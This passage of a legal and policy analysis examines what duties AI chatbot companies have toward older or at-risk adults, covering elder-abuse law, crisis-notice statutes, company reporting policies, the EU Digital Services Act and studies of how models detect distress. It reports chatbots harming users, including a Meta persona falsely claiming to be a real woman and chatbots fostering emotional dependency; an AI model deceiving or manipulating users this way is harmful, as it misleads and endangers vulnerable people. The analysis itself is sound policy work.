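Under *Winn*, a neglect claim against most AI companies is very weak. The court required the defendant to have taken on significant responsibility for needs that a healthy, competent adult would manage alone, such as food, hygiene and safety. It thought "circumscribed, intermittent, or episodic" contact would not normally be enough. Even home visits may not be enough. Horvitz & Levy, a law firm, describes a later case in which nurses came ten times to treat a woman's wound, which got worse before she died. The appeals court found no caretaking relationship, and a granddaughter was already looking after the woman's basic needs.

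The test in *Winn* is whether the defendant has taken responsibility for the person's care. Sustained contact alone does not meet it, even though some people talk to a companion chatbot for hours every day. The man in conversation C has told a general assistant that he has stopped his insulin, but the assistant's provider has never agreed to manage his insulin. A bad reply might be negligent, but it would not be neglect under the Act.

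A device sold specifically to look after someone comes closer to meeting the test in *Winn*. Suppose a company promises a family that its device will remind their diabetic father to take his insulin and will telephone them if he misses a dose. Because of that promise, the family stops visiting daily. The alerts fail, the company ignores complaints about them, and he dies. The company has arguably taken over one basic need, which is all that *Winn* requires. The company would answer that it sold only a reminder and that he still injected himself. To get the enhanced remedies, the family would also have to prove recklessness, and ignored complaints are much better evidence of that than a single software fault.

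The *Lines* complaint includes a claim of negligent undertaking, which may suit this family better. People are liable under this claim if they take on a task to protect someone and do it carelessly. It does not require custody or a caretaking relationship, so the family could rely on the broken promise.

### Product liability as the alternative

Product liability is generally a better fit for deaths and injuries. It has no minimum age, can protect bystanders such as Adams, and, under strict liability, does not require proof that the company was careless. The plaintiffs in *Raine*, another of the twelve coordinated cases, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That test concerns the product and applies whether or not OpenAI was anyone's carer.

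Courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot is a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) covers the defences that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, raised in a case brought after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, that the company provided a service rather than a product, and that it owed no legal duty. In May 2025 a Florida judge allowed the case to proceed. The case has since settled, according to Legal Examiner's *AI Chatbots Used as Therapists, Companions*, so no appeals court will use it to decide these points.

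Product liability would not help the man who spent $15,000 on gifts, because strict liability generally does not compensate people who have lost only money. He could sue under consumer protection law, but a private lawsuit over $15,000 can easily cost more than it recovers. The state could also sue. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI partly under Florida's consumer protection statute, which allows higher penalties for deceiving people aged 60 or over, but those penalties go to the state. A financial abuse claim under an elder-abuse statute could return his money and pay his lawyer, so these statutes would be most useful against AI companies in cases like his.

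## What chatbot laws and company policies require

A lawsuit under an elder-abuse statute comes after the harm, but since 2025 legislatures have also passed laws on what a chatbot provider must do during a conversation, when there may still be time to prevent it. These laws mostly concern suicide, and none of the major ones requires a provider to contact a protective agency. Providers sometimes report users to the police under their own policies.

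### Crisis notices in California and New York

California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across many conversations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, summarises the duties. An operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must show a notice with the details of a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without identifying users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses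 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees.

The law covers more products than the word "companion" suggests. According to the committee's analysis, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, because many of them recall earlier chats and use emotional language. The California Broadband & Video Association, an industry group, thinks the definition is too broad. The law exempts voice-activated speakers only if they do not sustain a relationship with the user, so it probably covers a device like ElliQ, which is designed to keep older people company.

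New York's law, in force since November 2025, has the narrower definition that the industry group prefers. It covers only products that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

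In both states, the company has to tell only the user. No employee has to read the conversation, and the user decides whether to call. That leaves an adult in control, but it does little for someone too confused or frightened to call.

California has gone further for children with a 2026 law that requires an operator to alert a child's parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). This requirement would be hard to copy for adults at risk because they have nobody with a parent's authority over them. An 81-year-old woman's closest relative, for example, may be a nephew who is using her bank card to steal from her.

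### California's AB 1988

AB 1988, a bill by Assembly Member Gail Pellerin, would have brought a human into the process when a user made a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The company would have had to judge this from context, not from keywords alone.

The first such statement would have triggered a warning that encouraged the user to seek human support and gave contact details for 988, the national suicide and crisis line. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop its normal replies until a human moderator had read the statements in context, chosen a course of action and recorded the reasons. The company would have set the moderator's options in a published policy, and these could have included ending the pause, closing the account or notifying "any appropriate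 contacts or authorities".

The bill would therefore have guaranteed some human review, which a duty copied from California's bank rule would lack. It might also have led to reports of abuse. If the moderator was a nurse and the conversation made her reasonably suspect that someone was abusing an elder, California's existing law would probably have required her to report it. But the bill itself let each company decide whether to contact any authority.

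The bill also set no deadline for the moderator. An earlier version had a fixed 20-minute pause and no human review, and the bill's findings cite crisis counselling research in favour of "time-based pauses". That research supports a short break better than one that could last all night if the company has too few moderators. An isolated person might have only the chatbot to talk to at that hour.

AB 1988 passed the Assembly in May 2026 but never had a Senate hearing. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that the bill's author had all three scheduled committee hearings cancelled, the last on 26 June. No later action has become public. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so a legislator would have to reintroduce the proposal.

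### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines chatbot services to include any publicly available AI system that people can use to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The definition depends on what the system can do rather than how the company markets it, so general assistants probably qualify, but later regulations will determine which services the duties cover.

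Sookman (2026), a Canadian technology lawyer, describes the crisis duty. It applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or says they intend to harm themselves or do something that could kill or seriously injure another person. The service must then immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them interact with a human.

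The bill also covers harm that the chatbot itself does. Operators would have to reduce the risk that it will pretend to be human, or that it will use manipulative techniques to encourage emotional attachment in a way that may lead the user to withdraw from other people. A Meta persona assured Thongbue Wongbandue that it was a real woman before his death, and these provisions fit his case much better than California's elder-abuse Act does. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a new regulator could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

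C-34 does not require companies to report users to the police. Under section 58, a company would have to disclose its criteria and procedures, if it has any, for passing conversations to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police when someone may kill or seriously injure another person. In an article for the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms objects that companies will take this as encouragement to report. He argues that they would monitor more conversations and send the police more false alarms because the penalties are large and the duties are vague.

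Neilson is right that a company cannot interrupt a crisis without first detecting it, and that detection means scanning many harmless conversations. His claim that companies would have to refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the police, is less convincing. On Sookman's account, companies would direct the user to those services, which sends nobody a transcript. A company that never reports users could also comply with section 58 by stating that it has no procedure for reporting them.

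The bill is not yet law. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reported that the Commons heritage committee would hold at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The amendments discussed in that article mostly concern social media, particularly the ban on accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. DLA Piper expects that the bill could take years to come fully into force, even if Parliament passes it quickly.

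### Dangers that the laws leave out

The table compares what would trigger a crisis response under the two statutes and the two bills.

| Danger | SB 243 (in force) | New York (in force) | AB 1988 (not passed) | C-34 (in committee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user talks of suicide or self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user intends to injure someone seriously | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user is neglecting their own basic needs | Only if it counts as self-harm | Only if it counts as self-harm | Only with intent or desire to harm themselves | Only with suicidal thoughts or intent to self-harm |
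| The user is confining or exploiting someone else | No | No | Only with intent or desire to harm | Only if the act could cause death or serious bodily harm |
| Someone else is abusing, neglecting or exploiting the user | No | No | No | No |

Other American laws seem to follow the same pattern. Sookman lists child protection, intervention over self-harm and safeguards against emotional dependency among the features that state chatbot laws share, but lists nothing specific to older or disabled adults. No US chatbot law or prominent 2026 bill is publicly known to require a report to adult protective services, although states have considered so many AI bills that an obscure one may.

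The woman in conversation A would not get a crisis notice under any of the four, because she is not thinking of hurting anyone. Even if she did get one, a suicide line would not help her much.

The son in conversation B does not want to hurt his mother, so AB 1988 would probably not have applied to him. C-34 might, because its test is whether he intends an act that "could" cause death or serious injury, and locking a woman with dementia in a room could kill her if there is a fire. If a company read the bill that way, its chatbot would interrupt him and direct him to a crisis worker. This might help him if he is exhausted, but his mother would still depend on him to tell someone.

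The man in conversation C is a borderline case. Stopping insulin can be as deadly as an overdose, but he has not said that he wants to die, so a system designed to detect suicidal language may miss him. If he adds that he no longer cares whether he lives, all four would probably apply. Under California or New York law, the chatbot could then refer him to a suicide hotline, although he needs a doctor. C-34 suits him better because it requires the service to be appropriate to the situation.

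One likely reason for the gap is that legislators have been responding to particular deaths. California named its 2026 children's law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, and DLA Piper says C-34's crisis duty is almost certainly a response to a mass shooting. A rule for suicide is also easier to write, because the company can show everyone the same hotline number. When a relative is the danger, a legislature has to decide whether the company should tell anyone other than the user, and if so, whom.

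### Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrest

Companies already make that decision themselves when they report a user to the police without being asked. Two cases from 2026 show what can go wrong if they report too little or too much.

In June 2025, OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account used for conversations about gun violence. An automated system had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it, but they found no credible and imminent plan and did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) points out that detection had worked. The question was how serious a conversation had to be before the company reported it.

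OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister later that month that it had made its criteria more flexible, and repeated this in a public notice in April. It may now report a user who has not explicitly discussed the target, means or timing of planned violence if it sees a potential risk of imminent and credible violence. The change makes OpenAI less likely to miss an attack, but it also means reporting more people on the basis of a prediction.

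The Florida case shows the opposite risk. In late September 2026, a woman wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities. Police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She said she had used Claude as a diary, according to Cybernews. The arrest does not establish guilt. Cheon and colleagues note that some threat laws are written on the assumption that the writer communicated the threat to another person, so a court may have to decide whether writing to a chatbot is enough.

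Neither case involved an adult at risk. But anyone who thinks of a chatbot as a diary might write about being abused by a nephew or locked in a room as freely as this woman wrote about the sheriff, and a report of family abuse can also lead to an arrest.

### What six companies disclose

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 documents. They asked when a company is justified in reporting a private conversation to the state, and how fully the companies disclose their own conditions for doing so.

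Their starting point was contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that passing it on violates privacy if it breaks those norms. A patient's confession to a doctor can properly go to a specialist but not to an employer. Since chatbot conversations have no settled norms yet, the researchers chose a protective baseline, under which the company uses a conversation only to reply and has to justify anything else. They then drew on the rules for health records, stored communications and psychotherapists to write eight criteria:

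1. The conversation reveals a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety.
2. The harm is imminent.
3. The target is identifiable.
4. A human being decides, on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company has published the factors that count.
5. The recipient suits the risk, so threats to others may go to the police but self-harm does not.
6. The company passes on only the information needed.
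7. The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user.
8. The company publishes its procedure in advance and tells the user about the report once the danger has passed.

The researchers normally require imminence and an identifiable target, with narrow exceptions, such as when someone has bought a gun for an attack but has not set a date. Suitable recipients, separate control over punishment and telling the user afterwards are recommendations, while the rest are requirements. The researchers left out the seventh when assessing the companies because it concerns the state.

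Three of the authors independently judged each company on eight points, counting advance notice and later notice as separate points. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments.

OpenAI disclosed the most. Only its safety notices limit police reports to imminent risks of harm to others and say that staff review the case first. It was also the only company to say, in an August 2025 notice, that it was not sending self-harm cases to the police. Only Microsoft said that it limits the information it passes on. Google and xAI did not say who might receive the information. No company required an identifiable target before making a report, said which facts would lead to one, or promised to tell the user afterwards.

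Even OpenAI's good result depends on which of its documents takes priority. Its general privacy policy, updated in September 2026, allows much wider sharing with governments than its specific notice does, including when the company decides that someone has broken the law. The researchers first gave priority to the policy, and on that reading no company limits its reports to violence. They later gave priority to the notice. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

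The study covers only published policies, not what companies do. In the Florida case, Anthropic's staff reviewed the messages before the company reported them, although its policies do not promise this. A company may therefore be more careful than its policies suggest, but its users cannot know this. The companies can evidently write more precise policies when they want to. Meta's alerts to parents and OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which can notify a person the user named in advance, both have published rules on which conversations qualify and who checks them.

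Cheon and colleagues argue that vague criteria may also make people say less, even when they need help. They cite a fall in views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. This evidence is indirect, because looking up an article is different from telling a chatbot about a relative. Nobody has yet shown that referral policies change what older people confide.

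### Referral in conversations A and B

The clauses that Cheon and colleagues quote are enough to test whether each company's policy would permit a report, assuming privacy law allows one.

| Company | Conversation A: the nephew has her bank card | Conversation B: the son locks up his mother |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not under the April notice; possibly under the privacy policy, if the nephew has broken the law | Probably not under the notice, which concerns planned violence; possibly under the privacy policy |
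| Meta | Yes, to prevent abuse or fraud, "on and off our Products" | Yes, to protect the user or others |
| Microsoft | Yes, if she is a customer and the victim of a crime | In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury; possibly otherwise, to protect the public |
| Anthropic | Yes, to prevent serious harm to a person or to property | Yes, if it believes that the mother faces serious harm |
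| xAI | Yes, to protect a customer's rights and property | Yes, to protect the personal safety of any person |
| Google | Yes, to protect a user's rights or property | Probably, to protect the safety of the public |

Most of these answers need a qualification. The nephew may only be doing his aunt's shopping, in which case there is no crime or harm to report. Microsoft's clause on crime victims comes from a company-wide document that may not apply to its chatbot, Copilot. A company whose policy permits a report is not obliged by that policy to make one. No chatbot company is publicly known to have reported suspected elder abuse.

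The policies are also a poor guide to how a company would treat the woman's request for secrecy. None of the quoted clauses requires the company to get the victim's consent or consider whether she has capacity. In its terms, Anthropic reserves the right to report information from or about a user to law enforcement "at our sole discretion". A company with wording this broad could report the nephew against the woman's wishes, or ignore a woman who begged for help, without breaching its own policy.

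Cheon and colleagues propose criteria under which a company should not report conversation A to the police, because a risk to property alone never justifies a report. The criteria fit conversation B badly. The mother is easy to identify as the person at risk, but confinement that has gone on for months is not "imminent" in the way that a planned shooting is. Cheon and colleagues' worked examples cover fiction, threats, preparations for an attack, and a mixture of self-harm and violence, but not a user who is already mistreating a relative.

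This limits what we can conclude about safeguarding from the study. Its health-privacy standard comes from the federal rule on serious and imminent threats. The same regulations have a separate provision on victims of abuse and neglect, which allows disclosure to a protective services agency in some circumstances without an imminent threat. Criteria based on that provision would probably change the result for both conversations. A visit from a social worker is also much less intrusive than an arrest, so it may not need such a strict test.

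None of the quoted clauses names protective services as a recipient. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI refer to "government authorities", which would include a county APS agency or an English council. Microsoft's clauses on unrequested reports name only law enforcement. Where a policy describes a procedure, as OpenAI's April notice does, the final recipient is the police.

For the son in conversation B, who receives a report could matter more than whether one is made. APS might arrange day care for his mother, while the police might treat his messages as a confession to false imprisonment. Cheon and colleagues suggest a separate court review before the state punishes someone for a conversation, but this would not protect him because it covers only punishment for the words themselves. Prosecutors could still use his messages as evidence that he locked the door.

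## When a company knows enough to report

Every reporting duty that might apply to an AI provider depends on what somebody knows, believes or suspects. A neighbour who hears a blow through the wall knows about it at once, but it is not obvious when a chatbot company knows that the son in conversation B locks his mother in. His message goes to the model that writes the reply, perhaps to a classifier that scores it, and occasionally to an employee who reads it.

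### Three legal triggers

Reasonable suspicion is the easiest trigger to meet. California defines it as a suspicion based on facts that could cause a reasonable person in a similar position, drawing on their training and experience where appropriate, to suspect abuse. A nurse who reviews chats may therefore have to report something that an engineer could overlook.

Texas's "cause to believe" sounds more demanding, but the reporting chapter does not define it. It seems to be met when the facts would lead a reasonable person to believe there is abuse. Actual knowledge is the hardest to prove because it depends on what someone knew, not what they should have worked out.

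The duty to report also depends on whether the law requires actual knowledge of abuse or only reasonable suspicion. A reviewer who reads conversation B knows that the son wrote that he locks the door, but not whether he does it. One believable sentence can be enough for reasonable suspicion, but text alone may never give her actual knowledge.

| Who or what has processed the message | Reasonable suspicion | Cause to believe | Actual knowledge |
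|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | Probably not, because no person has considered the facts | Arguable, because the company holds the facts | No, on the ordinary meaning |
| A classifier, which flags it | Unsettled; more likely if the flag specifically indicates abuse | Unsettled, but stronger than without a flag | Probably not until somebody reads it |
| An employee, who reads it | Yes, if a reasonable person in her position would suspect abuse | Yes, if the account is credible enough | Of the message, yes; of the abuse, only if she has good grounds to accept it as true |

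### How a company comes to know something

The law ordinarily treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in doing their jobs. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, attributes an employee's knowledge to the company if that knowledge is material to her duties. A safety reviewer's knowledge of conversation B clearly qualifies. An engineer who glimpses the same conversation while fixing a fault is a harder case, because assessing users' safety is not her job.

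Courts disagree about whether a company knows everything its employees know between them. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, even if no single employee knew enough. In 2010 another federal appeals court rejected that approach in a case about false claims to the government. The disagreement matters for chatbot providers because one reviewer might read about a missing bank card in March and another about a nephew's temper in June, and neither might know enough alone to report.

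English-speaking courts outside the United States sometimes decide whose knowledge counts as the company's by looking at the purpose of the rule in question. In *Meridian* (1995), two investment managers at a Hong Kong company had secretly bought shares in a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required their employer to disclose the holding as soon as it knew of it. The Privy Council treated the managers' knowledge as the company's, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by not watching its staff.

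None of these cases involved a fact that only software had processed. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents, so its rule on employees does not extend to a chatbot. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a more similar case in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that two algorithms had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known of a mistake, the court asked what that side's programmer had known. On that approach, an AI provider would usually know nothing about the mother in conversation B, because the engineers who built the model had never heard of her.

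The opposite argument relies on purpose, as in *Meridian*. If a bank replaced its fraud team with software and ignored every alert, a court might well refuse to let it plead ignorance. A chatbot company that builds a classifier to find abuse and stores the results is in a similar position. The argument is much weaker for a company whose model has merely answered a message, since the same reasoning would mean the company knows everything any user has ever typed.

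### Reports of child sexual abuse material

American law already requires online services to report one kind of abuse, apparent child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of such material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This non-profit clearinghouse passes reports to the police. The law firm Orrick (2024) notes that "provider" means an electronic communication service or a remote computing service, two terms from federal privacy law.

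U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the fines for failing to report and requires providers to preserve what they report for a year. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a service with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. The earlier maximums were $150,000 and $300,000. The law does not require a provider to monitor users or search for material.

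This duty is easier to apply than one for adult safeguarding would be. The image is usually the evidence of the crime, so an employee who sees it has little else to establish. Software can also recognise copies of a known image by comparing digital fingerprints, often after a person has examined an earlier copy. A new sentence about a locked door has no earlier copy to match, and whoever reads it still has to decide whether it is true and whether it describes abuse.

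### Article 18 of the EU Digital Services Act

The European duty covers many more crimes. Article 18, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a past, present or likely crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of someone. The service must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot identify the country, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol.

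Article 18 is easier to trigger than section 2258A because suspicion is enough. Conversation B could qualify, because unlawfully confining a woman who could not escape a fire threatens her safety. Conversation A would not qualify unless the nephew had also threatened his aunt, and conversation C involves no crime. The Act's preamble gives trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism as examples, but it is unclear which other offences qualify. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026) summarises a seven-week consultation that included a question about which national offences people thought the article covered.

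It is also unclear whether chatbots are hosting services, which the Act defines as services that store information provided by a user at the user's request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one because it stores the prompts users write and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build. They rely partly on the claim that search engines are hosting services too, though they acknowledge that scholars disagree about this. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), chatbots are hard to fit into any of the Act's categories.

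The argument for hosting holds even without the point about search engines. Someone who goes back to last month's conversation expects the company to have kept it, so her messages look like information stored at her request. The company could answer that it stores them only to generate replies, but that answer is stronger for a temporary chat than for one saved in her account.

OpenAI seems to accept that at least part of its business is hosting. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ChatGPT chat interface among the services covered and refers to notices under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. But the letter also covers a developer forum and a catalogue of custom GPTs, which fit the definition of hosting more easily, and it does not mention Article 18.

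A recent decision on ChatGPT leaves the question open. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce wider risks, including those to users' mental well-being. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* reads the decision as covering only the parts of ChatGPT that retrieve information. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but leave open whether the chat function will be designated separately.

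Article 18 binds hosting services of every size, so it does not depend on that designation. A provider that saves conversations for European users would be wise to assume that it applies. Hosting status also partly protects the provider from liability for what users store.

### The incentive not to look

Like California's bank rule, section 2258A and Article 18 penalise only a company that knows about abuse and stays silent. A company could respond by raising the score at which a classifier flags a message, or by letting software handle flags without human review. It might also never build a classifier for elder abuse, even without a bad motive, because there are always other things to build.

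American courts place only a narrow limit on deliberate ignorance. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A company that switched off its abuse flags after a lawyer warned it about them would be at risk, but a company that had never had such flags probably would not be.

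Companies do not always follow this incentive. Large providers scan for known child abuse images and send millions of reports a year, although the law does not require them to scan. They have strong reasons to do so, including their reputations, and matching image fingerprints is cheap and accurate. There is no comparable technology for detecting elder abuse, and no comparable public pressure to look for it.

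Compulsory monitoring would remove the incentive but greatly reduce users' privacy. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 describes reportable abuse, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million conversations, it would find 90 real cases and flag about 10,000 others. Employees would have to open more than a hundred private conversations for each real case, not counting any effect on protective agencies. These figures are invented, but the problem arises with any rare harm unless the classifier makes extremely few mistakes.

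The Digital Services Act also rules out a general obligation to monitor, and in the United States compelled searches would raise constitutional problems. A narrower rule could require a person to review the serious flags that a company already produces. This would require no new scanning, but it would give the company a reason to produce fewer flags.

### What models notice

A duty triggered by software would also depend on what the software can detect. People often mention trouble in passing, and *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how six models responded to such remarks. The Oxford researchers wrote nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. In each, a scripted user made five worrying remarks while asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as replying to a friend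 and working out a budget. In the mildest domestic abuse script, the user's boyfriend keeps an eye on her spending and texts a lot when she is out.

The researchers either put all five worrying remarks in the 21st message or spread them over the conversation. Two mental health support workers set the minimum acceptable reply for each scenario, from gently suggesting support to dealing with the danger before the task. Across more than 7,400 conversations, including controls without any worrying remarks, every model did worse when the remarks were spread out.

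| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Models sometimes acknowledged the user's distress and still failed the standard. GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers wanted more than that in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 did not acknowledge the distress in 57% of the spread-out conversations.

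The study tested replies to users, not decisions to report them. A model can recognise danger and still answer badly, and even when it answers well, an employee may never hear about the conversation. The models also ran without the safety classifiers and memory that consumer products add, and the scripted user sounded like a young person. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often a company would detect elder abuse. But the woman in conversation A may well mention her bank card, an unpaid bill and her nephew's temper weeks apart, and a system that judges each message separately would probably miss the pattern.

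The GrandGuard benchmark of risks to older users shows that a model can recognise a risky prompt and still reply unsafely. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 95% of the risky prompts when Fan and colleagues asked it directly, but replied safely to only 45%. Clear instructions improve detection. When given a written policy on risks to older people, one safety filter caught 86% of risky prompts, up from 38%, without retraining, and about 95% of its flags were correct.

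That result weakens any claim that companies cannot look for these risks, but it does not show that they already know about them. If a model would identify abuse when asked but nobody has asked, the company has information it has not yet examined. The filter's flags would also be correct much less often in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of all messages are risky.

Existing filters may have no label for abuse that a user discloses. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks, the lists that define what filters detect and tests measure. Of the 144 categories they could reliably classify, 104 concerned the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covered a child's disclosure that another person was harming them.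 Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, lists child abuse as something a reply must not encourage.

The audit concerned children and looked only at published definitions, so an unpublished filter for abused adults may exist. But the same problem arises with the woman in conversation A. She asks for nothing forbidden, and a harmless reply about bank cards would pass a filter that checks only output. Egal and Taskin add that every classifier they audited exists to block, filter or refuse. Blocking her message would leave her worse off, and flagging it helps only if someone has decided what should happen next.

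Even a good classifier may not show when the company should have known. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system from Sword Health, a digital health company that employs most of the researchers. The system looked only for self-harm and harm to others, in simulated conversations. It detected 92% of the conversations that psychologists considered unsafe, but only 57% of the individual unsafe messages. When more than one psychologist thought a conversation was unsafe, they chose the same message as the start of the risk in only 61% of cases. This disagreement matters because a law that requires a report "immediately" needs a starting point.

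### What text cannot show

Better detection would not tell a company who is writing. A user who mentions grandchildren may be 45, and the age checks that chatbot companies have introduced are mainly meant to identify children. In California, someone can qualify for protective services by age alone at 60 but not at 59. Disability is even harder to determine, because the legal definitions usually depend on how an impairment affects someone's life. Repeated questions, for example, could come from dementia, anxiety or a poor internet connection.

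The account may also be sincere but wrong. People with dementia sometimes falsely believe that relatives are stealing from them, but dementia also makes them more vulnerable to theft. Suzanne Adams's son told ChatGPT that his mother had tried to poison him, and he later killed her. If someone had reported his messages as a disclosure of abuse, the report would have named her as the abuser.

Fiction causes a similar difficulty, since a novelist's draft of conversation B could match the son's message word for word. More than one person may also use an account. A carer may type for the person she looks after, and a nephew who has his aunt's bank card may also have her password. If the company messaged the aunt's account to ask whether she was safe, the nephew could read the message and answer it.

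The chatbot could ask more while the woman is still in the conversation. Egal and Taskin tested six consumer chatbots with five invented disclosures, and none of the 30 replies asked the open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. In conversation A, such a question might be "What happens when you ask for the card back?" Her answer could distinguish shopping from theft better than another classifier would. It would also give the company more grounds for suspicion, so a badly designed duty to report could discourage the company from letting its chatbot ask.

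## Whether a company may disclose the conversation

Even when a reviewer knows enough to suspect abuse, the law may forbid the company to disclose the conversation. In the United States, the obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute from 1986. Data protection law in Britain and the EU is more permissive, provided that the company has a suitable ground for sharing.

### The federal ban on disclosure

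The Act covers two kinds of company that serve the public. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for customers, as a cloud storage company does. One company can be both. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) cites a case in which a court treated Facebook as an electronic communication service for unopened messages and a remote computing service for opened ones.

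Section 2702, in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, bars both kinds of provider from knowingly disclosing the contents of a customer's stored communications to "any person or entity", including a worried daughter or a charity as well as the state. Contents include any information about the substance or meaning of a message, so the ban also covers a paraphrase. Providers also may not give a government body a customer's name, address or other records. Users can sue a provider that knowingly breaks these rules.

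The Act has nine exceptions that allow a provider to disclose the contents of a communication. One allows providers to send reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but Congress wrote no equivalent for adult protective services. A report about an adult at risk therefore has to fit one of the general exceptions.

### Exceptions that could cover a safeguarding report

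Consent is the simplest basis for disclosure. The user who wrote the message can agree to its disclosure, and a chatbot could ask her during the conversation. A company might argue that she already agreed by accepting its terms of service, but courts look at how clear such terms are. In two cases about email scanning, the same federal judge found Google's terms too vague in 2013 and Yahoo's clear enough in 2014. A general clause about disclosure to government authorities would be a poor substitute for consent when the user has just asked the chatbot to tell nobody.

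The emergency exception lets a provider tell a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. State and county agencies are governmental entities, so the company could call APS about the man in conversation C who has stopped his insulin. The exception might also cover conversation B if nobody could reach the mother in a fire. It is harder to apply to slow neglect, because a woman whose carer feeds her too little may be in no urgent danger for months, and once she is, a visit may come too late. The exception does not cover financial exploitation unless the loss endangers the victim physically, for example because she can no longer buy medicine.

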